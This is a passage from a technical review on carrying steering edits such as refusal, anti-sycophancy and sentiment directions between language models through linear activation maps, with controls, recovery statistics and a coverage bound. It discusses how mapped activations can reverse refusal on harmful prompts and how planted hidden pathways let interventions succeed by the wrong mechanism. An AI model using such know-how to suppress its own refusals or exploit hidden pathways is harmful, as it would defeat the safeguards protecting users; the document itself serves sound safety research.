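Because P comes first, the score is large when the replacement makes a likely token unlikely. If it's small, no next-token outcome can have changed much. By Pinsker's inequality, which *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) applies to a language model's predictions, the probability of any set S of tokens satisfies

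|P(S) − Q(S)| ≤ √(KL/2).

A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. The most likely token also cannot change if the KL divergence is below m²/2, where m is the gap between the two highest probabilities. For a gap of 0.4, this threshold is 0.08.

The guarantee covers one token, and the divergence adds up over an answer. If the experimenter replaces the activation at every step and each step contributes 0.02, the total after 100 tokens is 2. The bound on the change in probability is then 1, so it doesn't rule out any change.

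A poor map can also produce a low KL divergence. The replacement affects only the last token, so the later layers can still use the target's own activations for the rest of the prompt through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. The map's quality will then have little effect on the result if the last token's activation holds little that the later layers can't recover. It helps to compare the result with the KL divergence when the replacement is the target's average activation, or the mapped activation of a different prompt. A good map should give a far lower value than either.

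Replacing the activations of a whole prompt is much harsher. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped activations from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one. The map looked excellent, with an average cosine of 0.97 between mapped and true activations and an R² of 0.88. Zhang and Xin scored answers to 396 multi-step reasoning questions rather than measuring KL divergence.

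| Activations at the chosen layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Target's own | 8.8% |
| Target's own, put back by the same procedure | 8.8% |
| Mapped, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Mapped, rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Mapped from another question | 0.5% |
| Random, of the right length | 0.0% |

The unscaled activations were about 80 times too short, but correcting this hardly helped. Putting back the target's own activations did no harm, so the procedure itself wasn't the problem. The result is limited because it covers only one pair of models and the small target answers few of these questions anyway, but the drop from about 35 correct answers to 3 is large.

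A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error perpendicular to the true activation, with about 23% of its length. In the refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, a push of 10% to 80% of the typical activation length, depending on the model, was enough to make the target refuse at least half of all harmless prompts. Errors in arbitrary directions usually have less effect than a well-chosen push, but an error of 23% at every position isn't negligible.

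A failed replacement does not mean that an edit will fail. Replacement requires the map to reproduce everything that the later layers use, whereas steering keeps the target model's activation and adds one direction to it. When Zhang and Xin added a small amount of the mapped activation instead of replacing the original, accuracy stayed at about 9%. Like replacement, this did not measurably improve the answers, but the target model still worked.

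### Why average text says little about rare prompts

An average over ordinary prompts can hide a complete failure on a few. Suppose the target begins a refusal with probability 0.99 on a harmful prompt, and the replacement reduces this to 0.01. Counting only the two outcomes, refusing and not refusing, the KL divergence is

0.99 log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5.

If one test prompt in a thousand is like this, it adds 0.0045 to the average. An average of 0.02 is compatible with such a reversal on one prompt in 225. If the test set contains no harmful prompts, the reversal doesn't affect the score.

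The test can also be blind to the edit's direction. Let r be a refusal direction of length one, and suppose r·x has the same value c for every source activation x in the test. Choose any vector u in the target's space and change the map to

M′ = M + urᵀ, b′ = b − cu.

The new prediction is M′x + b′ = Mx + b + (r·x − c)u, which equals the old one on every test prompt. The KL divergence is therefore the same to the last digit. But the carried direction changes from Mr to

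M′r = Mr + u,

and u can be anything. On real text r·x varies a little, so the test does constrain the carried direction, but only weakly if the prompts have nothing to do with refusal. Held-out R² has the same blind spot.

It is therefore better to run the test on harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and to report these results separately, along with the worst cases. Even then, the test only replaces activations with mapped versions of those the source produces naturally. Steering can push the target's activations to places that neither model reaches on any prompt, and only running the edit shows how the later layers respond there.

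## Testing the carried edit against controls

The direct way to test whether a carried edit matches the native one is to run the target with each edit and compare its behaviour. CKA, held-out R² and stitching don't apply the edit, and when Armstrong and colleagues used mapped activations to correct a weaker model's mistakes, R² was almost unrelated to the share of mistakes corrected. A carried edit can also have a large effect simply because the target reacts to any disturbance, so the comparison means little without controls.

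### Calculating recovery

Suppose the target refuses 4% of the test prompts without an edit, 92% with its native refusal direction, 80% with the carried direction and 5% with a random direction of the same size. The carried direction's recovery is

(80 − 4) / (92 − 4) = 76/88 ≈ 86%,

and the random direction's is

(5 − 4) / (92 − 4) = 1/88 ≈ 1%.

The carried edit's 86% recovery needs to be compared with the random direction's. If the random direction had produced 75% refusals, its recovery would be 81%, and the 86% would mostly reflect the target model's tendency to refuse whenever something disturbs its activations.

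Recovery is unstable when the native edit has little effect. With 64 test prompts, one extra refusal changes the recovery in this example by less than 2 points. If the native direction raised refusals only from 4% to 10%, one extra refusal would change recovery by 26 points.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, sets a minimum for the ratio's denominator. Working within a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, Shan took the difference between activations for "next" and "previous" on prompts about numbers, added it to activations on prompts about letters, and measured the log-odds of the "previous" answer against the "next" answer. A case counts only if the denominator, the native change in log-odds, exceeds 0.000001. This threshold prevents division by zero but doesn't filter out noise, so a useful minimum would have to be much higher. Shan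 also reports the change in log-odds itself, which remains meaningful when the ratio doesn't.

Log-odds also help when refusal rates saturate. If both edits make the target refuse every prompt, recovery is 100% even if one edit is twice as strong as it needs to be. The log-odds of refusing would still differ, and so would the refusal rates at a lower strength.

A recovery above 100% is not a sign of a better map. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a similar puzzle within single models, where replacing one learned direction of an activation often changes the output more than replacing the whole activation. For a small change Δ and an output with gradient g, the effect of the whole splits into two parts,

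g·Δ = g·PΔ + g·(Δ − PΔ),

where P projects onto the learned direction. The first part can exceed the total only if the second is negative. In one sentiment task, a learned direction moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as the whole activation did, so the rest of the activation must have been pulling the answer back. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained the direction to reproduce the whole activation's effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. The recoveries of 101% to 103% in the refusal experiments are therefore best read as "about the same effect".

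### Matching the size of the push

A control has to push as hard as the real edit. Most studies give the two vectors the same length, but a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, match the side effect instead. For a small push of strength c along a direction v, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the push is about

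½c² · vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the predictions react to each direction. They chose c separately for every direction so that the average divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They never used the test results to choose it.

Their main experiment steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, which here means siding with a mistaken user. Random directions had on average 26.5% of the real direction's effect. To a first approximation, opposite directions have opposite effects, so the effects of random directions should average out to zero. The 26.5% must therefore come from the disturbance itself, which made the model less sycophantic regardless of direction. Shan subtracts the average recovery of 32 random directions from the real direction's recovery, which removes this kind of general response.

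### What each control rules out

No single control covers every way in which a meaningless edit can succeed.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if it has little effect |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the target | Any push of this size changes the behaviour |
| Direction orthogonal to the native one | The push works without any component along the native direction |
| Random source direction sent through the map | The map turns almost anything into an effective direction |
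| Map refitted on shuffled pairs | The effect doesn't depend on which activations correspond |
| Map followed by a random rotation | Only the size of the mapped vectors matters |
| Carried direction at the wrong layer | The vector disrupts the model wherever it goes in |
| Carried direction for another concept | Any meaningful direction works |
| Sign-randomised direction | The type of prompts matters, not their labels |
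| Edit of size zero | The editing code itself changes the output |

Some of these controls overlap. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.011 in the large Llama. A random direction is therefore already almost orthogonal to the native one, so a control chosen to be exactly orthogonal adds little. A harder control uses random directions drawn from those along which real activations vary. Luo and colleagues did this with the top eight principal components.

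Rotating the map is also redundant when testing a single steering direction, because a random rotation turns Mr into a random direction of the same length. It is useful when a test sends many different directions through the map.

Sending random source directions through the map can expose a problem that random target directions miss. The connector described earlier, which assigns every prompt to one of two typical activations, "refuse" or "comply", sends about half of all random source directions to exactly the refusal direction. A random target direction would have no effect, so the carried edit would look specific if that were the only control.

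A map refitted on shuffled pairs is also a stricter control than a random direction. Least squares makes every mapped vector a linear combination of the target activations in the training data, so the vector tends to lie along directions in which those activations vary.

The wrong-layer control is harder to interpret. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a good direction can legitimately work at both. Even the native edit may fail at a distant layer, as it did in the first half of Qwen2.5-72B's layers.

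Comparing the carried edit with one random control direction isn't enough. If k of B control directions do at least as well as the carried one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so 19 draws can't give a p-value below 0.05. Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 after correcting for three families of controls. With 100 draws per family, the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so they used 320 per family.

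Even if the carried direction beats these controls, it may represent a different concept from the intended one. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy directions on pairs of prompts about the same fact, with the user wrong in one and right in the other. Across two models and two scoring methods, results improved in all four combinations when the user was wrong but got worse in three when the user was right, so the directions may have made the models contradict users in general. A comparable check for refusal is whether the carried direction also makes the target model answer "no" to harmless yes-or-no questions.

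### Why sign-randomised directions are a difficult control

A difference-of-means direction is the average of the differences dᵢ between activations on paired prompts, such as a harmful request and a similar harmless one. To build the control, the experimenter randomly flips the sign of each dᵢ before averaging. The control uses the same prompts and method, but without consistent labels.

It might seem that the concept should cancel out. It does in the average, but the average also becomes short, and rescaling it to full strength magnifies whatever is left. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine between such a direction and the real one has a standard deviation of roughly

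A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖),

where u is the real direction at length one and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs doesn't appear, so collecting more of them doesn't help. In Qwen3-14B, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation 0.58. A quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the direction they were supposed to be a control for.

The problem is worst for concepts whose pairs differ almost entirely along one direction. If every pair differed only along the refusal direction, A would be 1, and every sign-randomised control would be the refusal direction or its opposite.

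The real anti-sycophancy direction beat all 320 random directions and all 320 drawn from the principal components, but four of the 320 sign-randomised directions beat it, so it failed the test. Those four were similar to the real direction, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, which explains the failure and makes it less discouraging. Luo and colleagues kept the negative verdict and recommend reporting the cosines alongside it.

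They also compared the effects of all 960 control directions with their cosines to the real direction. The average effect was 29% of the real direction's at a cosine of about 0, 73% at 0.3 (an angle of 73 degrees), 85% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.9. If carried directions behave similarly, a map can be badly wrong about the direction and still recover most of the effect. The exact curve may not hold elsewhere, because the figures cover one behaviour at one layer of one model and mix different kinds of controls. But high recovery is weak evidence that the map has found the native direction.

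### Checking that the test can succeed

The test needs positive controls, which are edits that should pass, because a test that rejects every edit would also reject every negative control. The native edit is the obvious choice. If it doesn't beat random directions in the target, we can't conclude anything about the carried edit from the experiment. For the map, an easy positive control is a pair of neighbouring layers in the same model, where a good correspondence certainly exists.

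Positive controls sometimes fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether removing a feature from a model's activations harms predictions of the matching word most. As a positive control, the experimenters removed the direction that most directly raises that word's probability. The test detected this in 79% and 100% of cases at two layers of Pythia-160M, but in only 55% and 7% at two layers of Pythia-410M, so a negative result at the 7% layer would have been almost uninformative.

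A direction passes Luo and colleagues' strictest test only if it beats all three families both on average and on the items it helps least. As a positive control, they tested steering from English to French, which passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the test isn't impossible. Anti-sycophancy steering in Qwen3-14B failed partly because some items moved the wrong way. The score fell by 1.5 on the seventh-worst of 128 items, although the average rose by 4.2.

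### Comparing the effects of many pushes

In another experiment, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses an intervention to test the map as a whole, without any particular edit. The experiment takes the difference between activations from different texts and adds this vector to model A's activation at one token position. It sends the same vector through the map into model B and records how each model's next-token predictions change. Subtracting each model's average change over all vectors removes the response that any vector would cause. The map passes if the median correlation between the remaining changes in A and B exceeds 0.2.

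They tried this test on four layer pairings in small Pythia models, with 480 pushes in each. They compared it with a descriptive rule that accepts a map if either its held-out R² or the models' CKA exceeds 0.5. Besides the true map, they tested five null maps, which a sound test should reject. The scores in the table are medians.

| Map | R² | CKA | Accepted by descriptive rule | Correlation of effects | Accepted by intervention test |
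|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 |
| Fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| True map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted to random data with the target's covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 | 0 of 4 |
| Fitted to a target with random weights | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 of 4 |

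The descriptive rule accepted 12 of the 20 null evaluations, and the intervention test accepted none. The descriptive rule passed a map if either its CKA or its R² was high enough. CKA alone accepts all 12 of those nulls, while R² alone accepts only 2. For protein models, the descriptive rule accepted 12 of 15 null evaluations, and the intervention test again accepted none.

An earlier version of the intervention test overwrote the activations at every position with a single vector, which drove both models towards the same frequent words. As a result, a meaningless control scored 0.70 and the true map only 0.39. Pushing the activations at only one position fixed this almost completely, even without subtracting the average.

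The test is best used to reject bad maps before anyone builds a safety edit. It compares predictions over the same tokens, so the two models need a common vocabulary. Its score is a correlation, which ignores size, and a map that made every push ten times too weak would score the same. The score also summarises hundreds of general pushes, so a map could pass and still lose the refusal direction. The models tested had at most 410 million parameters, and other nulls might pass the test.

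### Large effects that fail the controls

Syed's study of models trained on insecure code is the clearest warning against judging an edit by its effect alone. It covered four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Before this training, each model put code into 4 of its 115 answers to a fixed set of prompts, and afterwards each put code into between 43 and 76.

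In each model, the native direction is the average final-layer activation after this training minus the average before it. Subtracting it at the last token of the prompt removed code from between 21 and 51 answers in each model. Syed counts an effect as specific if every control produces less than half of that effect. The controls were a random direction, an orthogonal direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or source. The native directions passed this test in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. Gemma's failed against the first random direction but passed against three other random directions.

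Syed then carried the directions between models with ridge maps. Six of the twelve transfers had almost no effect, including all three into Gemma. Each of the others removed code from between 13 and 46 of the 115 answers, a reduction of 11 to 40 percentage points. (The paper calls the counts "points".) Dividing these reductions by the native ones gives the approximate share of the native effect that each transfer recovered.

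| Source → target | Fewer answers with code, native edit | Fewer answers with code, carried edit | Recovery | Controls failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 38 | 43 | 113% | Random, wrong |
| Qwen → Llama | 51 | 46 | 90% | All three |
| Qwen → Ministral | 38 | 25 | 66% | Random, orthogonal |
| Gemma → Ministral | 38 | 20 | 53% | All three |
| Gemma → Llama | 51 | 23 | 45% | All three |
| Ministral → Llama | 51 | 13 | 25% | All three |

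All six failed at least one control, including two with recoveries of 90% or more. Syed concludes that linear maps between model families can carry influence over behaviour but not targeted control.

A more specific explanation is that the carried vectors were probably much longer than the native ones. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, the random directions that Syed matched to the native vectors changed at most 2 of the 115 answers. Those matched to the carried vectors had at least half the effect of the carried vectors themselves, which for Qwen to Llama means at least 23 answers. Both kinds of control are random directions at the same layer of the same model, so apart from chance they can differ only in strength. Rescaling the carried vectors to the native length would show whether a weaker but specific effect remains, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

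Editing the final layer's output at the last prompt token is unusually crude because it directly affects only the first token of the answer. The edit affects later tokens only through the text already written. If a model tends to open with code, any edit strong enough to change the first token may stop it from doing so.

The data are also limited. Syed used the same 115 prompts to compute the directions, fit the maps and measure the results, and a map fitted on so few prompts can reflect only a small part of the activation space. The measure searches for text patterns typical of code, so it can't distinguish good answers without code from useless ones. Fifteen of the prompts were already about coding. The number of Llama's unedited answers with code varied from 72 to 83 between runs, a difference nearly as large as the smallest effect of a carried edit.

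All of this limits what we can conclude about linear maps in general, particularly as refusal directions carried in the same way were specific in a study of 110 pairs of models. It doesn't make the carried edits look better, since an edit that works no better than a random push isn't worth carrying.

### Good retrieval without an effect

A map can also match activations to the right text without influencing behaviour. Cárdenas Piepereit fitted small neural networks as maps between models' middle layers and tested them on 20 unseen questions. For three pairs of left-to-right models, the mapped activation's nearest neighbour was the correct target activation 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing.

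The intervention test gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a question's mapped activation, and let the model generate 25 tokens. The target model then encoded the generated text, and the test checked whether the nearest of the 20 questions was the right one. The control used a different question's mapped activation.

| Source → target | Retrieval before injection | Right question injected | Wrong question injected |
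|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, and it was barely significant (p = 0.047 after correction). Its 23.3% rate is seven hits in 30 trials. Each pair's trials were ten questions repeated three times, so as few as three questions could account for all seven hits. The text was also only loosely related to the question. Given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

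The Mistral results are hard to interpret because no run injected Mistral's own activation for a question as a positive control. Either the map or the procedure could have caused the failure. Assuming the trials are independent, zero hits in 30 rules out a success rate like Phi-3's, but not one just below 10%.

Zhou and colleagues did include such a ceiling in their test with countries and capitals. In the German model, its own activations for the inserted country made that country's capital more likely in 98% of cases. The rotated English ones did so in 85%, and random activations with the source's mean and covariance in about 50%. Taking 50% as the baseline, the recovery is

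(85 − 50) / (98 − 50) ≈ 73%.

English activations inserted without any map did worse than 50%, so the rotation matters. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the starting layer for each language by how well the native and rotated activations did there, which favours the rotation. Random activations may also be too easy a control. Replacing any country's activation makes the original capital less likely, so other capitals may become more likely whichever country's activation replaces it. Inserting a third country's activation would test this.

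### Unusual activations and dormant pathways

An edit that beats its controls may still work by a different mechanism from the native one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions produce activations the model doesn't have on ordinary inputs. Suppose a class of activations fills a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it lies √2·r from the centre. The paper reports the same kind of displacement in real models for three methods, including adding a mean difference.

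Displacement is harmless for the behaviour in question if the later layers ignore it. It causes trouble when it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a toy network, and a version with three hidden units shows how it works. For an input x, let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network computes its output entirely from h₃. The first unit carries x but has no effect, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and replace the activation's component along v with its value for another input x′. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the output becomes

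2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

The intervention succeeds perfectly, although v has no component along h₃. It reads the difference between the inputs from a unit with no influence and writes it into a dormant unit.

To detect this, the experimenter removes the part of v that can't affect the output and repeats the intervention. That leaves h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the intervention no longer has any effect. Another check compares how much real activations vary along the two parts of v.

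Steering can also activate dormant units, even though it doesn't copy a value from another input. Adding v itself raises h₂, which raises the output. The sentiment directions that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma could be a real example, since they worked well despite their low cosines with the native one. They may have used a dormant pathway, or a second route that Gemma also uses on ordinary text. The mechanism matters less to someone who only wants safer behaviour than to a researcher explaining the model, but an edit that works through an unusual pathway gives less reason to expect the same effect on prompts outside the test.

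Measuring how far the edited activation lies from normal ones isn't enough to validate the edit. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the benchmark prompts, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. Distance from the nearest normal activations was a poor guide to this dependence. In a pronoun task, successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than those that didn't (AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46).

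Checking neurons further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron in ordinary runs with the same output, reran the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test identified interventions that succeeded through planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 or more when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. For a refusal edit, one can record the ranges on prompts that the target refuses by itself, then test whether the carried refusals persist when the neurons are held within those ranges. If they don't, the edit probably relies on a different mechanism from the target's own refusals.

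It is uncertain how often this happens without planted pathways. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in a grammar task at the final token, but only for directions that Liu and Chen had trained to succeed while avoiding the genuine one. Training directions to succeed is risky in general. In the pronoun task with planted pathways, 81% to 100% of trained directions' successes came mostly from those pathways, except where each neuron stayed within its normal range. A ridge map is fitted without using the edit's effect, so the fitting does not reward reliance on such pathways.

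### Fitting the map by intervention

Some methods use interventions to fit the map in the first place. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation with a scale factor for each model, Q_s for the source and Q_t for the target. After rotation, the first k coordinates are supposed to hold the information that both models use for a task. An intervention replaces only those coordinates:

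h′ = Q_t⁻¹[(I − D)Q_t h_t + D Q_s h_s],

where h_s and h_t are the two models' activations and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. (If the widths differ, D also adds or drops coordinates.) Training adjusts the rotations until the target behaves as the source's information says it should. It runs in both directions and also within each model, which discourages the method from using information that doesn't affect behaviour. The reported score is that of the worst direction. A steering direction r would arrive in the target as Q_t⁻¹DQ_s r.

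Grant's method is stricter than stitching. In small recurrent networks trained to count symbols, a stitched hybrid was nearly perfect with a map of rank 2, while Grant's method needed about four dimensions. Stitching replaces the whole activation, so it needs only one working activation for each answer. Grant's method leaves the rest of the target's activation in place, so the transferred part has to be compatible with it. The method can also reveal differences that CKA misses. The hidden states of a recurrent network and a transformer were fairly similar by CKA, but swapping information between them worked poorly. The transformer recounts the symbols at every step, so changing its stored count does little.

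Grant also tried the method on versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, some fine-tuned to be toxic and others not. Information transferred better between toxic versions than between toxic and non-toxic ones. Non-toxic versions showed no significant difference, so the comparison is only early evidence that the method could work as a diagnostic.

Fitting a map by intervention trains it to reproduce an edit's effect on behaviour, which is what transferring a safety edit requires, but that effect then no longer provides an independent test of the map. If the training data consist of prompts that the source refuses or answers, the rotations are trained to carry refusal, so high recovery on similar prompts mainly confirms that training worked. Grant's method also can't guarantee that the shared coordinates exclude irrelevant activity, and training for behaviour led to planted pathways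 in Liu and Chen's experiments. A map fitted this way should therefore be tested on edits and prompts not used in its training, and compared with controls fitted by the same procedure, such as rotations trained on scrambled labels.

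## Whether the map's training data cover the edit

A map can capture how two models correspond only along directions in which its fitting texts vary. If an edit uses a direction along which those texts hardly vary, the map can lose the edit even when both models represent the concept in the same way. One research group found that maps failed whenever they were applied to a new subject. In a second study, the group traced the failure to the fitting texts and found that a few extra prompts could fix it.

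### Maps that fail on a new subject

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, from March 2026, Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps from five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to four smaller ones. They used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On unseen questions from the same set, the maps had an R² of about 0.50 for TruthfulQA and 0.40 for GSM8K. They then refitted each map on only 200 questions from one set and tested it on both. The table shows the average R² over the 20 pairs of models.

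| Fitted on | Tested on truthfulness | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| Arithmetic | −1.73 | 0.26 |

The collapse occurred in all 20 pairs, in both directions. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space, so a map works only for the subject it was fitted on. A month later, *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) gave this as a reason to train maps directly on the final task instead of fitting them beforehand.

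An R² of −3.83 means that the squared errors were 4.83 times as large as those of always guessing the average. A map doesn't have to be wrong about everything to score this badly. Its squared error on a new set of n texts splits into two parts,

Σ‖y − ŷ‖² = Σ‖(y − ȳ) − (ŷ − m)‖² + n‖m − ȳ‖²,

where ȳ is the average true activation in the new set and m is the average prediction. The first part measures how well the map predicts differences within the new set, and the second how far off its average is. Arithmetic problems resemble one another, so their activations probably vary little, and the second part can dominate. Suppose they have a variance of 1 around their average. If the map predicts half of this variance but misses the average by a squared distance of 4.3, then

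R² = 1 − (0.5 + 4.3)/1 = −3.8.

A ridge map with an offset always maps the average of its fitting texts correctly. If it maps the average of a new set incorrectly, it must have mapped the difference between the two averages incorrectly. A refusal direction is also a difference between two averages, so the same error can affect safety edits. A map fitted only on harmless questions has no data on how harmful questions differ from them, just as a map fitted on truthfulness questions has no data on how arithmetic differs from those. Armstrong and colleagues didn't separate the two parts of the error, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from the averages.

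Within a single subject, rotations scored worse than even ridge maps fitted on shuffled pairs. Their average R² was −0.56 for truthfulness and −1.29 for arithmetic, compared with −0.27 and −0.22 for the ridge maps. But a pure rotation can't rescale activations or add an offset, and these limits can lower its R² without affecting a steering direction, whereas a ridge map fitted on shuffled pairs can limit its errors by shrinking its predictions towards the average. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), rotations carried steering directions from Gemma into Llama better than linear regression did. Averaged over layers, they came within 5.6 points of the native directions on the study's faithfulness score.

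The correlation between R² and the share of mistakes corrected was near zero (about −0.07), but the pairs hardly differed in fit, since the best R² of every pair lay between 0.62 and 0.68. Each pair's correction rate was also the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, which adds noise. The correlation therefore suggests only that small differences in R² don't predict which pair works best. A map with an R² of −3.83 could still work worse than one with 0.5.

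### Seven maps for the same tools

In November 2026, in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong and colleagues kept the models and tools fixed and changed the fitting texts. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools between them:

- The refusal direction, which they tested by steering 10 of the models. (Mistral-7B's own direction was too weak to serve as a reference.)
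- A correctness direction, which picks answers to multiple-choice questions. It is the average, over 50 labelled questions, of the activation for the right answer minus the average for the wrong ones. The answer whose activation extends furthest along it wins.
- A sentiment probe, the difference of means between 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

The researchers trained the general map on 5,400 ordinary questions, 600 from each of nine domains. For other maps, they added unlabelled prompts of the kind that the tool works on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, the candidate answers to 200 questions from each benchmark, or 256 reviews. They didn't use any of these prompts to define or test the tools. In the row with "a few" prompts, they added only 16 of each kind of instruction, the candidate answers to 10 questions per benchmark, or 10 reviews. The table shows recovery, except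 for sentiment, where it shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the transferred probe and the target's own probe.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions | Truthfulness questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic only | 2% | −66% | 15% | −32.0 |
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | −7.8 |
| General, with a non-linear map | 54% | 27% | 74% | −10.0 |
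| General, plus a few of the tool's kind | 102% | 43% | 90% | −4.1 |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | −0.9 |
| General, plus all of the tool's kind | 102% | 88% | 98% | +0.2 |
| Only prompts of the tool's kind | 101% | 87% | 99% | −1.4 |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | −42.0 |
| Control: random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | −37.3 |

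The large negative numbers for science questions come from the baseline, which is the model's accuracy when it ranks the answers by their probability. Llama-3.1-70B gets 58% right this way and 82% with its own correctness direction. Using a meaningless direction is equivalent to choosing one of four answers at random, which gets about 25% right, so its recovery is about (25 − 58)/(82 − 58), or −138%.

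The kind of text used to fit the map mattered far more than the amount. For refusal, 512 prompts of the right kind did almost twice as well as 5,400 general questions, and a more flexible map didn't help. For example, one prompt told Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming. The refusal direction transferred from Qwen2.5-7B by the general map didn't change the answer. When the fitting texts also included harmful and harmless instructions, the transferred direction made the model refuse, as Llama's own refusal direction did.

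The 102% figure applies to a single strength for each target, the lowest at which the native direction made the model refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. Over the whole range of strengths, recovery was 95% with the added instructions and 67% with the general map. That 95% is about the most this method could achieve, because the maps work on activations rescaled to length one, and the target's own direction computed from such activations reaches only 96%.

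The activations used to fit the map need to resemble those on which the tool operates, not just cover the same topic. The general texts already included 600 questions from the same science benchmark, yet recovery was only 16%. The correctness direction acts on a question followed by a candidate answer, but the general texts contained questions without candidate answers.

For refusal, 16 prompts of each kind were usually enough. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs with different random draws and pairs of models. The worst run reached 44%, and six of the eight weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target. That model's own direction has one of the smallest effects, which makes recovery noisy. Correctness on science questions improved much more slowly, from 43% with 10 questions to 65% with 25 and 83% with 100.

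In the same study, maps fitted on one of the nine domains had an average R² of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the others. The worst result, −3.82, again came from fitting on truthfulness and testing on arithmetic. But a single linear map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47, almost as good as nine separate maps. The domains therefore don't need incompatible maps, and the earlier failures came from extrapolating beyond the fitting texts. Fitting on varied texts isn't enough by itself, because a map fitted on eight domains still had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth.

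### The coverage score

A short calculation explains why a map loses some edits and keeps others. Suppose the target's activations follow the source's linearly,

y = Ax + b + noise,

both on the fitting texts and on the prompts that define the edit, and that the noise averages zero whatever the value of x. If r is the source's steering direction, the target's own direction is then Ar on average. Putting Y = XAᵀ + noise into the earlier ridge formula, M = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, and averaging over the noise gives M = AS, where

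S = XᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

The carried direction is therefore ASr instead of Ar. To see what S does, take a principal direction of the fitting activations and let s be their sum of squares along it. S multiplies the component of r along that direction by s/(s + λ). If the fitting texts vary strongly there, this factor is close to 1 and the component survives. If they hardly vary, it is close to 0. The coverage score is the share of the edit's length that remains,

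c = ‖Sr‖ / ‖r‖.

Proposition 1 in the November study states what follows from these assumptions. The average carried direction differs from the average native one by

−λA(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹r,

and the angle θ between them satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖ · ‖r‖ / ‖Ar‖,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof takes three steps. The part of r that S removes has a length of at most ‖r‖√(1 − c²), because the squares of s/(s + λ) and λ/(s + λ) never add up to more than 1. A then stretches this part by at most ‖A‖. Finally, the sine of the angle is at most the length of the resulting error divided by the length of Ar.

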